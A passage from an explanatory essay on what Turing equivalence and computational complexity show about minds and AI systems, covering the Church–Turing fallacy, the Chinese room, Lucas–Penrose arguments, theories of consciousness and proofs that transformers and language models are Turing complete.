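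Aaronson gives the example of the decision problem, which Turing and Church showed to be unsolvable. In 1956 Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a restricted version, the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A machine can solve this version by checking every string up to that length, but even with binary symbols there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000. Gödel noted that a machine that needed only about n or n² steps could replace the mental effort of mathematicians on yes-or-no questions. They could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, they would have no reason to think further. Whether such an efficient method exists is equivalent to P versus NP, which Turing's proof leaves open even though it would matter more to a working mathematician than the unrestricted problem.

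Computability also can't explain why we know one number and not another. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" also picks out exactly one number, and a simple program is certain to find it. Both numbers are computable, yet nobody would have said that the second was known. Aaronson's explanation is that we can quickly write out the digits of the first from its formula, but we have no method that provably finds the second comparably fast.

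Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, also think that philosophers neglect complexity. They imagine choosing 100 guests from 400 philosophers, some of whom refuse to stay with each other, and put the number of possible choices at 3 × 10²⁷. The correct number is about 2 × 10⁹⁶, so checking every choice is even less feasible than they suggest.

The main objection is that complexity classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, while every actual system is finite. Theorists have proved that deciding who can win at chess on an n × n board takes exponential time. Real chess has an 8 × 8 board and finitely many positions, so a lookup table could in principle answer every question about it in a fixed amount of time. Strictly speaking, the theorem implies nothing about real chess. The label "efficient" can also mislead. Cuffaro compares a method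 that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which counts as efficient, with one that takes 2 to the power of n/1000, which doesn't. The second is faster for every input from 2 symbols up to about 25 million. At a billion steps a second, it could handle 50,000 symbols in about two weeks, while the first would not finish in any practical amount of time on an input of 2 symbols.

Such cases are rare in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, nearly all problems known to be solvable in polynomial time have a method with a modest exponent, such as one below 7. Aaronson adds that even an imperfect theory makes people commit to specific claims. For example, someone who thinks quantum computers will never be faster at anything useful has to attribute this to a flaw in quantum mechanics, fast algorithms for ordinary computers that nobody has found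 yet, or overheads that cancel out the advantage. These replies justify using complexity classes as a guide, but a statement about all large n is still not a statement about one object.

For a single finite object, one can count components instead. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that any circuit that decides the truth of every statement of up to 610 symbols in a certain logical language needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates. Such a circuit would not fit into the known universe even if each gate were as small as a proton. This limit holds even though the task is finite and a lookup table for it exists mathematically.

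Knowing how many gates are enough also narrows down what the sealed box with 300 switches and a lamp could be computing. There are 2 to the power of 2³⁰⁰ possible functions from the switches to the lamp. We can describe a circuit with 10,000 gates using at most 32 bits per gate: 14 for each of the gate's two inputs and 4 for what it does. Circuits of this size can therefore compute at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ different functions. If we learn that 10,000 gates can do the box's job, we can rule out almost all the possible functions, whereas we can't rule out any by learning that a Turing machine can simulate the box.

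## What Turing equivalence shows about minds

A brain, like the box with 300 switches, is a single finite object, and we learn equally little about either from the claim that a Turing machine could match its responses. Yet people have drawn large conclusions about minds from the claim that a Turing machine can simulate a person, which is an upper bound on what a person can compute, and from the claim that a person can do the work of any Turing machine, which is a lower bound. These arguments all need further premises, which are usually the disputed part.

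### From physics to the mind

One common line of reasoning has four steps:

1. A Turing machine can simulate every physical process.
2. The brain is a physical system, so a Turing machine can simulate it.
3. Therefore the brain computes.
4. Therefore the mind is a computation.

Step 2 follows from step 1, but step 1 is the bold physical thesis, which remains uncertain. Many writers have committed the Church–Turing fallacy described earlier by assuming that Church or Turing established it. In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, Copeland gives the example of the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. Johnson-Laird argued that anyone who accepts the thesis and thinks science can explain consciousness should expect a program to be able to model it, at least in the way programs model the weather.

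Piccinini suggests that the earliest example of the fallacy may be John von Neumann's 1951 remark that a finite network of idealised neurons could realise anything that people can describe completely and unambiguously. But one sentence can describe the halting function, and no such network computes it. The fallacy is easy to commit. In the blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini says he was astonished to find it in his own encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence. The printed text said that if Turing's thesis is correct, stored-program computers "can reproduce mental processes".

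Copeland uses oracle machines to show that the Church–Turing thesis does not imply that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. If the brain were an oracle machine, it would be a mechanism with exact rules, but no Turing machine could simulate it. The thesis would still be true, because it covers only what people can work out by rote. There is no good evidence that brains work this way, and Copeland offers the idea only as a hypothesis for science to consider, but the argument requires only that the thesis be compatible with such a brain.

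Step 3 fails even if step 1 is true, since the same reasoning would show that stomachs and storms compute. Computer models of the brain do not justify the step either. Piccinini explains that most equations describing complicated systems have no solution that can be written as a formula, so scientists use computers to approximate what the systems will do. They model neurons this way for the same reason they model the weather. A successful model is evidence that the equations are right, not that the neurons are computing.

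Some philosophers have tried to fill the gap with premises about thinking. Judson Webb argued in 1980 that people have finitely many internal states, can distinguish finitely many states of their surroundings, and build all their behaviour from a finite stock of basic actions. Turing had argued for similar limits, but only for people doing calculations, who must be able to tell one symbol or instruction from another. Piccinini replies that these limits need not apply to people doing something else. Neuroscientists' equations normally allow a neuron uncountably many states.

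Daniel Dennett argued that a psychological theory cannot explain intelligence by an intelligent part inside the head, so the smallest parts must do jobs that need no intelligence. The Church–Turing thesis covers procedures that need no intelligence, so he concluded that a Turing machine can carry out whatever those parts do. Piccinini accepts this for theories that explain behaviour by procedures. But a part of a mechanism need not follow a procedure. A heart valve, for example, opens because blood pushes it.

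There is another gap between steps 3 and 4. *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind* (Piccinini, 2009) distinguishes computationalism, the view that computations in the brain explain intelligent behaviour, from computational functionalism, which adds that mental states are purely computational. The brain might plan a route by computing, while the feeling of being lost depends on more than computation.

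To repair the argument, a defender would have to show that neurons compute in a sense that stomachs do not, that their computations explain mental abilities, and that a mind requires nothing more. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the first modern computational theory of the brain. They pointed out that a neuron, rather like a switch, either sends a signal of fixed strength or sends none. This is at least the right kind of evidence, because it concerns neurons in particular rather than physical systems in general, but Piccinini considers the likeness too inexact to settle the question.

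### Does a mind depend on its material?

Functionalists hold that what makes something a mental state is its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Most of them conclude that minds could be made of many different materials, a claim that philosophers call multiple realizability. Eliasmith reconstructs a typical argument for it:

1. Anything that has a mind is a cognitive system.
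2. Every cognitive system is a computational system.
3. For every computational system, some Turing machine gives a complete description of it.
4. So some Turing machine gives a complete description of each cognitive system.
5. The definition of a Turing machine does not mention any material.
6. So we can define cognitive systems without mentioning any material.
7. So we can define systems with minds without mentioning any material.

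Eliasmith's first objection is that "computational system" means a physical thing in step 2 and an abstract set of computations in step 3. He also considers that a functionalist might reply that this change of meaning does no harm if the computations include everything about the physical thing that matters for cognition. Two physical systems with equivalent Turing machine descriptions should then also behave alike in the ways that matter for cognition.

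Eliasmith compares two machines that decide whether an approaching object is a friend or a foe. They compute the same function, but one takes less than a second and the other nearly ten minutes. A foe might destroy the slow machine before it answers. A complete description of the function would leave out this difference in speed. Calling both methods efficient would leave it out too, because complexity theorists ignore constant factors, and here the factor is only about 600.

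Eliasmith also appeals to Kolmogorov's theorem, arguing that a machine has to run an extra program to imitate another. The theorem is about the length of programs, not their running time, so it doesn't show that imitation is slow, though the friend-or-foe example doesn't depend on it.

A functionalist can reply by including the deadline in the functional description, as in "identifies foes within a second", which specifies a time but no material. If engineers rebuilt the slow machine with parts that ran 1,000 times faster, it would answer in about 0.6 seconds and meet the deadline. Eliasmith's conclusion is similar. He thinks a useful classification of minds should set limits on time and complexity, and he adds that a system's physics determines which limits it can meet. Such limits may rule out many materials, but multiple realizability requires only that more than one can meet them.

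He also argues that Turing equivalence is both too hard and too easy to find in physical systems. To see why it can be too hard, suppose one person builds Eliasmith's four-state adding machine in silicon and another builds it from water pipes. A scientist finds both devices without knowing what they are for. If she describes one in terms of electrons and the other in terms of water molecules, she will get two enormous and different tables, and she may never discover the four states the designers had in mind.

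Suppose she finds a third device, built from a randomly chosen table. It also has a vast number of possible descriptions, and one of them may match a description of the water-pipe adder, so equivalence is too easy to find. Eliasmith concludes that claims of Turing equivalence are uninformative and untestable for unfamiliar systems such as brains.

Causal accounts of implementation partly answer this, because they imply that a random device will hardly ever match a complicated machine. The scientist can also experiment. If she feeds in two strokes and three strokes and gets five, then tries other pairs, she will soon suspect addition. With a brain, it is much harder to know which signals to count as inputs and at what scale to look for states.

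Functionalists also require more than Turing equivalence for two systems to be mentally alike. Putnam's version required the systems' states to correspond and to be related to each other in the same way. The silicon and water-pipe adders meet this condition because they have the same table. A laptop and the Game of Life do not, although the two designs are Turing equivalent. Eliasmith's case is strong against using Turing equivalence to decide which systems are mentally alike, but weaker against the idea that a mind could be made of something other than neurons.

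Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind …*, list other features that a comparison of functions leaves out. A standard Turing machine receives its whole input at the start, works alone, and leaves its answer on the tape, while a person acts as the world changes, does several things at once, and can keep going without producing a final answer. The list also includes continuous sensory input, true randomness, and the ability to examine one's own thinking.

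In one of Petters and Jung's examples, a program learns from a shuffled set of images, so its response to one image has no effect on which comes next. But a robot that turns its head changes what it sees, and what it sees affects where it turns next. Petters and Jung argue that the usual picture of a Turing machine fits the program but not the robot. They compare the Church–Turing thesis to a rule that all bricks are equivalent, which would not make all houses equivalent.

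They accept that none of these features lets a system compute a function that no Turing machine can. Given a full record of what the robot sensed, a Turing machine could work out all the robot's movements, except any that depended on true randomness. So their claim that such systems cannot be reduced to Turing machines is too strong if it is about which movement follows which input, but more convincing if it is about what the system does in its surroundings. A robot has to stop while the child is still in front of it, so calculating the correct movement the next day would not be enough.

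### A person with pencil and paper

Some people argue in the other direction, that human minds must be universal because anyone can follow the table of a universal Turing machine by hand and so run any program. The premise has good support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing wrote in 1948 that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". Conversely, Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that Turing's machines are "humans who calculate".

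The argument shows that a person with an unlimited supply of paper meets the lower bound, if we ignore tiredness and death. The paper provides the unlimited memory. Without it, a person has finite memory, like a laptop, and being part of a universal system does not make the person universal.

The person has to read a symbol, look up a rule, write a symbol and move along the paper. A thermostat could not do this with any amount of paper, but it is a modest achievement for a mind. Neary and Woods found a universal machine with six states and four symbols, so its table has only 24 entries and would fit on a postcard. Someone who knew nothing about the program could run it with this card, though a billion steps would take about 32 years at one step a second.

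This ability also reveals little about how the brain works. Chalmers accepts that people can "program" their brains by consciously following rules, but calls this a fairly incidental ability. In a 1948 passage that Piccinini quotes, Turing says that intelligence needs "initiative" as well as discipline, the ability to follow instructions reliably. He describes the task as finding out what initiative is in people and trying to copy it in machines.

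A better argument for likening minds to universal machines starts from how flexible people are. They can learn skills as different as chess, algebra and cookery. Computers are the most flexible devices people have made, because they have a general mechanism that can follow different instructions for different tasks. Perhaps the mind has a similar mechanism. Piccinini rated this among the most powerful arguments for a computational theory of mind, because nobody had worked out a good alternative explanation for skills such as problem solving. But people and computers could have similar abilities without working in similar ways, so the argument still needs evidence about the brain.

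Running a program also does not imply understanding what it does, which is the starting point of Searle's Chinese room argument from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the person uses the rules to produce answers that a Chinese speaker might have given. Searle points out that he could run such a program himself without understanding a word of Chinese. He concludes that no program is enough for understanding, because a program only specifies what to do with symbols, regardless of what they mean.

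The Chinese room argument relies on the fact that a person can carry out every step of any ordinary program. Copeland notes that it would not work against the hypothesis that the mind is an oracle machine, because nobody in the room could do the oracle's step by hand.

Even for ordinary programs, the Chinese room argument shows only that the person in the room need not understand Chinese. Chalmers defends the reply that the whole system understands. Suppose the rules simulate a Chinese speaker's brain, with one slip of paper for each neuron. Through the person, the slips affect each other in the same pattern as the neurons. Chalmers thinks this pattern produces the understanding and that the person only keeps it going. If the person memorised all the slips, there would be two minds in one head, and one need not know what the other knew.

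Chalmers also thinks that Searle confuses a program with a physical system that runs it. The program is a piece of text, but in a running computer voltages affect one another, much as neurons do. This answers the claim that nothing made of symbols could understand, though it doesn't prove that the room understands. For that, Chalmers needs his separate argument that mental properties depend on causal patterns. But neither he nor Searle thinks that a person understands every program they can run, and the inference from pencil and paper to a universal mind depends on an assumption like that.

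The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", meaning that they could come to understand anything that anyone could explain. The only limits he recognises are speed and memory, and people can extend both with technology. If aliens had a theory too long for a human brain to hold, we could store it in machines and study it piece by piece.

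The pencil-and-paper argument does not support the claim that people can understand any true theory. A person could spend years writing out the steps of an alien proof without seeing why the theorem is true. Deutsch himself regards explaining as a creative activity, different from following instructions. He also argues that a world partly beyond human explanation would be no different from a world with magic in it. Philosophers such as Colin McGinn reply that some true theories may be closed to us, as arithmetic is to rats, without being magical. It is hard to see what evidence could settle the matter, because someone can always say that an unexplained phenomenon only needs more time.

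### Do mathematicians exceed Turing machines?

The philosopher John Lucas, like Penrose, argues that human minds can do things that no Turing machine can. If they are right, the upper bound does not hold for minds.

Their arguments rest on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. He showed that for any consistent system of axioms and rules that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, some true statement of arithmetic has no proof in the system. Lucas argued in 1961 that if someone described a machine that was supposed to be his mind, he could find a statement that the machine could not prove and see that it was true, so the machine would not be his mind.

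Penrose gives a version based on the halting problem. He considers a procedure A that takes a Turing machine's number q and an input n, and stops only if it has established that machine q never halts on n. He assumes that A is sound, meaning that it never stops by mistake.

1. Consider running A on machine n with input n, for any number n. This task depends on only one number, so some Turing machine carries it out. Call it machine k.
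2. Now run machine k on the number k. This is the same as using A to find out whether machine k runs for ever on k.
3. If the run stopped, A would have established that machine k never halts on k. But machine k would just have halted on k, so A would have made a mistake.
4. Since A makes no mistakes, machine k runs for ever on k, and A never establishes this.

We have just established it, so we know something that A can't show. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not establish truths by any procedure they could know to be sound.

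The reasoning in the four steps is valid, but it depends on knowing that A is sound. Chalmers makes the corresponding point about Gödel's theorem. We can see that the unprovable statement is true only if we know that the system is consistent, and there is no reason to think that people can find this out for every system. Experts can be wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that it contained a contradiction. If our minds ran a procedure as complicated as a brain, we might be unable to tell whether it was sound. Penrose's conclusion allows for this, because it rules out only procedures that we could know to be sound.

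Turing had already considered a mathematical objection of this kind. As Piccinini explains, Turing pointed out that the limits apply to fixed machines that make no mistakes. Mathematicians make mistakes and learn new methods, and machines could do both. Piccinini adds that the changes to the machine must not be computable. Otherwise, a single larger machine could produce all the changes, and the argument would apply to that machine. The changes need not be uncomputable if the machine may be unsound, because step 3 then no longer leads to a contradiction.

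Notes from a 1949 discussion in Manchester, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, by Turing and others, record another reply. The mathematician Max Newman told Michael Polanyi that a definite rule produces Gödel's unprovable statements, so a machine can produce them too. We could add to A the fact that machine k never halts on k. The enlarged procedure would then miss a similar fact about another machine, which we could also add. A machine can keep making these additions just as a person can. To do better than every machine, a person would have to be able to continue beyond the point that any machine could reach, which is what Lucas and Penrose set out to prove.

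Copeland worries instead that the argument excludes too much. If A may use an oracle for the halting problem, and the list of machines includes those with the same oracle, the four steps still work. Mathematicians would then exceed these oracle machines, machines with an oracle that answers questions about them, and so on up the hierarchy. Penrose acknowledged that his argument extends this far and found this alarming. He suggested that human understanding need not be more powerful than all these machines, as long as it is not equivalent to any of them.

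Copeland suggests that Penrose might place the mind's power between that of Turing machines and that of the halting oracle. But the argument's four steps also work for machines with an oracle of intermediate power. If an argument excludes every machine that anyone can define this way, the most likely explanation is that its assumption about what people can know is wrong.

A mathematician answers only finitely many questions in a lifetime, and some Turing machine gives the same answers, so only an idealised mathematician who went on for ever could exceed every Turing machine. Piccinini notes that nobody has shown how to use human abilities to solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve, such as the halting problem. Lucas and Penrose have therefore not refuted the upper bound, though the failure of their arguments does not prove it.

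### Consciousness and causal organisation

Even if a Turing machine could match everything a person says and does, it might not feel anything. Computational functionalists think carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness as well as intelligence. Chalmers defends this view, but he doesn't base it on Turing equivalence or behaviour. He mentions the philosopher Ned Block's example of a giant lookup table, which could give the same responses as a person without having a mind.

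For Chalmers, what matters is a system's causal topology. This is the pattern in which its parts affect each other, at a level of detail fine enough to determine its behaviour. He calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves this pattern. Flying is not one, because an aeroplane on the ground can keep the same pattern of interactions among its parts. Chalmers argues that conscious experience is an organisational invariant, and his argument starts by supposing the opposite:

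1. Suppose a brain and a silicon system have the same causal topology but different experiences.
2. We could turn one into the other gradually, replacing neurons with chips that respond to signals in the same way.
3. Somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences. One might see red where the other sees blue.
4. Put both versions of the differing part into one head, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch changes the experience from red to blue and back.
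5. The causal pattern stays the same, so the person behaves as before and never reports a change.

Chalmers finds it absurd that someone's experiences could switch back and forth like this without the person being able to notice. He concludes that the supposition is false and that systems with the same fine-grained causal topology have the same experiences. It would follow that a computer with the causal topology of a brain has a mind. On this view, a good enough simulation of a mind is a mind, unlike a simulated hurricane, which is not a hurricane because it has no wind.

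The argument is weakest at the last step. Chalmers assumes that noticing must affect what a person does, and the experiment is designed so that the person's behavior cannot change. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the material will say that the experiment has cut the link between experience and report, which would be strange but not contradictory.

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, leads to the opposite conclusion about computers. On this theory, consciousness depends on how much a system's physical parts affect each other as a whole, beyond what they do separately. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Graham Findlay and colleagues (2024) applied the theory's measure to a small network of on–off units and to a simple stored-program computer that simulates the network exactly. By this measure, the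 network forms one integrated whole, but the computer breaks up into small pieces. They conclude that a computer could simulate a person, perhaps even neuron by neuron, without having that person's experiences.

Both sides appeal to causal organisation, but they mean different things by it. In a simulation, changing the number stored for one neuron changes the numbers stored for the neurons it affects. Chalmers holds that this dependence preserves the brain's causal pattern, even if every change passes through the same processor. Integrated information theorists argue that the processor, memory and clock have their own physical causal structure, which the program does not turn into that of a brain. The table compares their verdicts on three systems that match a conscious brain's responses.

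| System | Computes the same function? | Chalmers | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | yes | may have no mind | not conscious as the brain is |
| Neuron-by-neuron simulation on an ordinary computer | yes | conscious | not conscious as the brain is |
| Chips physically connected like the neurons | yes | conscious | could be conscious |

All three systems compute the same function, so neither side can use that fact alone to decide which are conscious. Turing equivalence would be an even worse test, since it requires only that a system could compute the function if given a suitable program, not that it is running one.

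Integrated information theory is controversial. Critics point out that a larger network without loops can give the same responses as a network with loops over a limited time. The theory classes the network without loops as unconscious, but no test of behaviour could confirm this. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of the theory's predictions about the brain, with 256 participants. The test did not find the lasting synchrony at the back of the brain that the theory predicted, although the results also went against parts of a rival theory. The experiment did not test what the theory implies about computers.

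Others doubt that a simulation could capture the right pattern. In *Two Flavors of Computational Functionalism* (2024), the first of a series of forum posts, Euan McLean distinguishes the claim that a perfect simulation of a brain's atoms would be conscious from the claim that a simplified simulation, running at the speed of a brain on a computer that could fit on Earth, would be conscious. McLean doubts the simplified version because evolution had no reason to separate the brain's software from its hardware, so there may be no level below which the details stop mattering. McLean also argues against the atomic version, on the grounds that whether something is conscious is an objective fact, whereas what it computes depends on interpretation.

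The reply to McLean's second point is the same as the causal reply to Searle. Once we require a system to have the right causal structure, we can no longer choose which computations it performs. Chalmers also has an answer to the worry about detail. Brains are full of random noise, so thinking can't depend on the tenth decimal place of some quantity. A simulation that ignored such differences might not do exactly what a given brain did, but it would do something the brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different. So a simulation doesn't need infinite precision, but a model of neurons alone may still not be detailed enough.

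The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that consciousness may depend on being alive. In *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (2026), he objects to thought experiments that replace neurons with chips. Some neurons seem to fire partly to clear away their own metabolic waste, so a perfect silicon substitute might need a metabolism too. Chalmers can answer that a chip has to reproduce only a neuron's effects on the rest of the system, whatever the chip is made of. But if only living cells can produce all those effects, nobody could gradually replace neurons with silicon chips, and the switch between red and blue could not exist.

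## What Turing completeness shows about AI systems

Arguments about AI systems often confuse the same two bounds as arguments about minds. Some people infer that because language models, programs trained to continue text, are Turing complete, they can do whatever a brain can. One could also argue that language models can't reason because they are not Turing complete. But that argument would imply that no brain or laptop can reason, since none has unlimited memory. The first argument needs more attention because several theorems seem to support it.

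### Hassabis and LeCun on general intelligence

In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly disagreed, writing that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that in theory a general architecture can learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He added that human brains and AI foundation models "are approximate Turing Machines".

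The word "approximate" presumably allows for finite memory, as when people call a laptop Turing complete. The word "learning" is harder to justify. A Turing complete system can compute any computable function if someone gives it the right program, but learning means finding the program. Suppose a computable learner predicts each digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits before it. There is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of what the learner predicts. This sequence is computable because the learner is, yet the learner gets every digit wrong. So no computable learner can learn to predict every computable sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Hassabis may have meant only that, for each computable function, a general architecture could learn it from suitable data. Even that weaker claim doesn't follow from Turing completeness.

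LeCun's main example was chess, which he said people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. This is compatible with Hassabis's claim, which assumes enough time and memory. Hassabis replied that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, given that their brains evolved for hunting and gathering. The invention of chess is better evidence of generality than the comparison with Turing machines, because it is something people have actually done.

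Hassabis doesn't treat Turing completeness as a measure of ability either. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he considered current AI systems "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence. By October he expected it within two or three years, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article about his Wall Street Journal interview. The same article describes a test he proposed in February, in which an AI system is given only the science known before 1901 and must work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Any Turing complete system can run a program that prints Einstein's papers, but the test requires an AI system to find the ideas without being given them.

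### How a transformer works

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token as a list of numbers, usually with information about the token's position, and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention compares a token with the tokens before it, scores each comparison, converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and mixes information from the tokens accordingly. A small network then processes the result. After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. A separate rule chooses one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that control these calculations, and they normally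 stay fixed while people use the model.

Theorems about transformers depend on several details of this process. A pass is one run through all the layers. The context window is the number of tokens the model can take in at once, and the model's precision is the number of bits it uses for each number. Models can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Ordinary transformers convert scores to shares with the softmax formula, which turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Many proofs instead use hard attention, which gives 100% to the highest score.

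### The first proofs

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that simulates it. They chose the weights by hand. For each step of the machine, the transformer outputs one item recording the machine's state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. The transformer then uses attention to find what the machine last wrote on the square it is now scanning.

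The proof relies on information about each symbol's position in the input. Without it, the transformers that Pérez and colleagues studied give the same output for any two inputs that contain each symbol in the same proportions. They can't distinguish ab from aabb, so they can't determine whether the number of a's is even, though they can determine whether there are more a's than b's. A fixed number of bits can distinguish only finitely many positions, so Pérez and colleagues allowed fractions of unlimited precision. They also used hard attention. They pointed out that a Turing complete network may still be unable to learn algorithms in practice.

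William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later studied transformers whose precision grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, which is about 20 bits for a million tokens. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) summarises this work and related results. In a single pass, such a transformer can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output, and a fixed number of layers allows only a chain of fixed length. If the transformer can write polynomially many intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the proof of the second result changes some details of the standard transformer design.

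Rule 110 illustrates how intermediate steps can help a transformer. Most theorists think parallel processing can't dramatically speed up predicting Rule 110's state. If they're right, no transformer with this limited precision can make the prediction in one pass for rows of every length. But a suitable transformer could write out the rows one after another until it reached the answer.

The limit on a single pass holds for every possible choice of weights, so it applies to whatever weights training produces. A proof of Turing completeness shows only that, for each Turing machine, there are weights that let the model simulate it, and training might never find them.

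### Existing models as universal machines

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) used a trained model instead of choosing the weights. With a limited context window and no randomness, such a model is a finite-state machine. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory and used a set of written prompts to make it simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. But separate software interpreted the model's replies and managed the memory, so the model did only part of the computation.

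In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) reduced this outside help to a simple loop that keeps a row of symbols. At each step, the loop shows the model the first two symbols, adds the model's reply to the end of the row, and moves forward by one symbol. This resembles the tag systems used in the proof about Rule 110. Schuurmans and colleagues translated the same universal machine into 2,027 rules for such a row, put the rules in a prompt for another Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and checked that it replied correctly to all 2,027 pairs of symbols.

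The model receives only the rules and two symbols at a time, so if its replies involve no randomness, these checks cover every situation that can arise in a run. This is a real result about trained weights, but the weights only look up a pair of symbols in a list of 2,027 rules, so an ordinary table could replace the model without changing the computation.

The proof also implies that a much simpler language model, a 4-gram model, is universal when it runs in the same kind of loop. A 4-gram model predicts the next token from the previous three, using only a table. Nobody would expect such a model to write an essay or prove a theorem, so universality in this sense can't explain why Gemini is better at these tasks.

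The simulation is also inefficient. If the row has n symbols, moving the imitated machine's head one square to the left takes 2n steps of the loop, while moving it to the right usually takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, a move to the left takes 200 calls to the model, and a move to the right usually takes 980,400.

The loop has to let the model reply with two symbols when the imitated machine needs more tape. Only 16 of the 2,027 rules produce two symbols, but without them the row of symbols could never get longer, and the system would not be Turing complete.

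*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves by construction that a single transformer can compute every computable function, given the right prompt for each. The prompt contains a program for a simple two-tape machine, and the transformer records the machine's run in its intermediate steps. The transformer therefore works like a universal Turing machine, with the prompt replacing the machine description on the tape. If an ordinary multi-tape Turing machine needs t steps, the transformer needs on the order of t log t.

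Qiu and colleagues also checked that the procedures that turn inputs into tokens and read answers from the output don't do the computation themselves. These procedures run in time proportional to the length of what they translate, and some computable functions take much longer to compute. The prompt can't contain all the answers either, because it is finite and there are infinitely many possible inputs. However, Qiu and colleagues chose the weights themselves, used hard attention and exact arithmetic, and let precision grow with the length of the run, so the theorem doesn't imply that any trained model has a prompt for every computable function.

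### Fixed precision and longer windows

Later work removed some of these assumptions. Li and Wang proved that a transformer's precision and number of weights can both stay fixed for inputs of any length, provided its context window can grow. The window has to be about as long as the tape the imitated machine uses, however many steps the machine runs. If a machine uses 1,000 squares of tape and runs for a billion steps, the window needs on the order of 1,000 tokens, though the transformer writes on the order of a trillion tokens in total.

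Li and Wang's transformer uses the window as a queue. In each pass, it reads the oldest token and adds a new one, so the tape keeps circulating through the window. Li and Wang also proved the converse, that a Turing machine can simulate any such transformer using about as much tape as the window has tokens. The length of the window therefore determines which problems transformers of this kind can solve. But here too, somebody chose the weights, and the transformer uses hard attention. Its positional information also changes with the length of the window, according to an explicit formula.

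In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) replaced hard attention with softmax. Softmax makes it difficult to pick out the exact square that a Turing machine is scanning, so they simulated counter machines instead. At each intermediate step, the transformer writes down a rule of the counter machine, and it works out the value of each counter by counting how often each rule has appeared so far. Without positional information, this works for inputs where only the number of symbols matters, such as a row of a's, but fails for palindromes, where order matters. Jiang and colleagues proved that transformers become fully Turing complete if they also receive suitable information about the relative positions of tokens.

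They also trained small transformers on tasks such as recognising prime numbers, with inputs of up to 100 symbols, and tested them on inputs of up to 300. For numbers written in binary, the models given relative positions scored 100% on every task and length. Without relative positions, the prime-number model scored 95% on inputs of up to 100 symbols, 0.4% on inputs of 101 to 200, and 0% on longer ones. These results concern trained weights and support the theory's prediction about positional information, but they cover only five arithmetical tasks, so they don't show that training can find every computable function.

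Precision may not have to grow much even with softmax. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* gives a construction in which the precision of the attention shares grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. For a run of 2⁶⁴ steps, the base-two double logarithm is 6, though the construction may need several times as many bits.

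### One model or a family of models

A deployed model has a fixed context window and fixed precision. Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that most proofs of Turing completeness use larger windows or more precision for longer inputs, and so describe a family of models rather than a single model. They compare this with circuits. For any problem a Turing machine can solve, there is a circuit for inputs of length 10, another for length 11 and so on, but nobody calls a single circuit Turing complete.

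To study a single model, Cui and colleagues include the software that decides which tokens the model sees when the text no longer fits in its window. They call this context management, and it makes an enormous difference:

- If the software replaces old text with a summary of limited length, the whole system is a finite-state machine. It can't recognise palindromes of every length, or check additions of every length.
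- If the software adds each new token to the end of a queue and removes one from the front, the system can do whatever a Turing machine can do with an amount of tape proportional to the input's length.
- If the model can read and write an unlimited external memory, the system can be Turing complete.

Several coding assistants use the first method when a conversation gets too long. Like a laptop, the finite-state machine may still have an enormous number of states. The third method can also overstate the model's contribution. Cui and colleagues note that if the software can run Python programs, the system is Turing complete whatever the model does.

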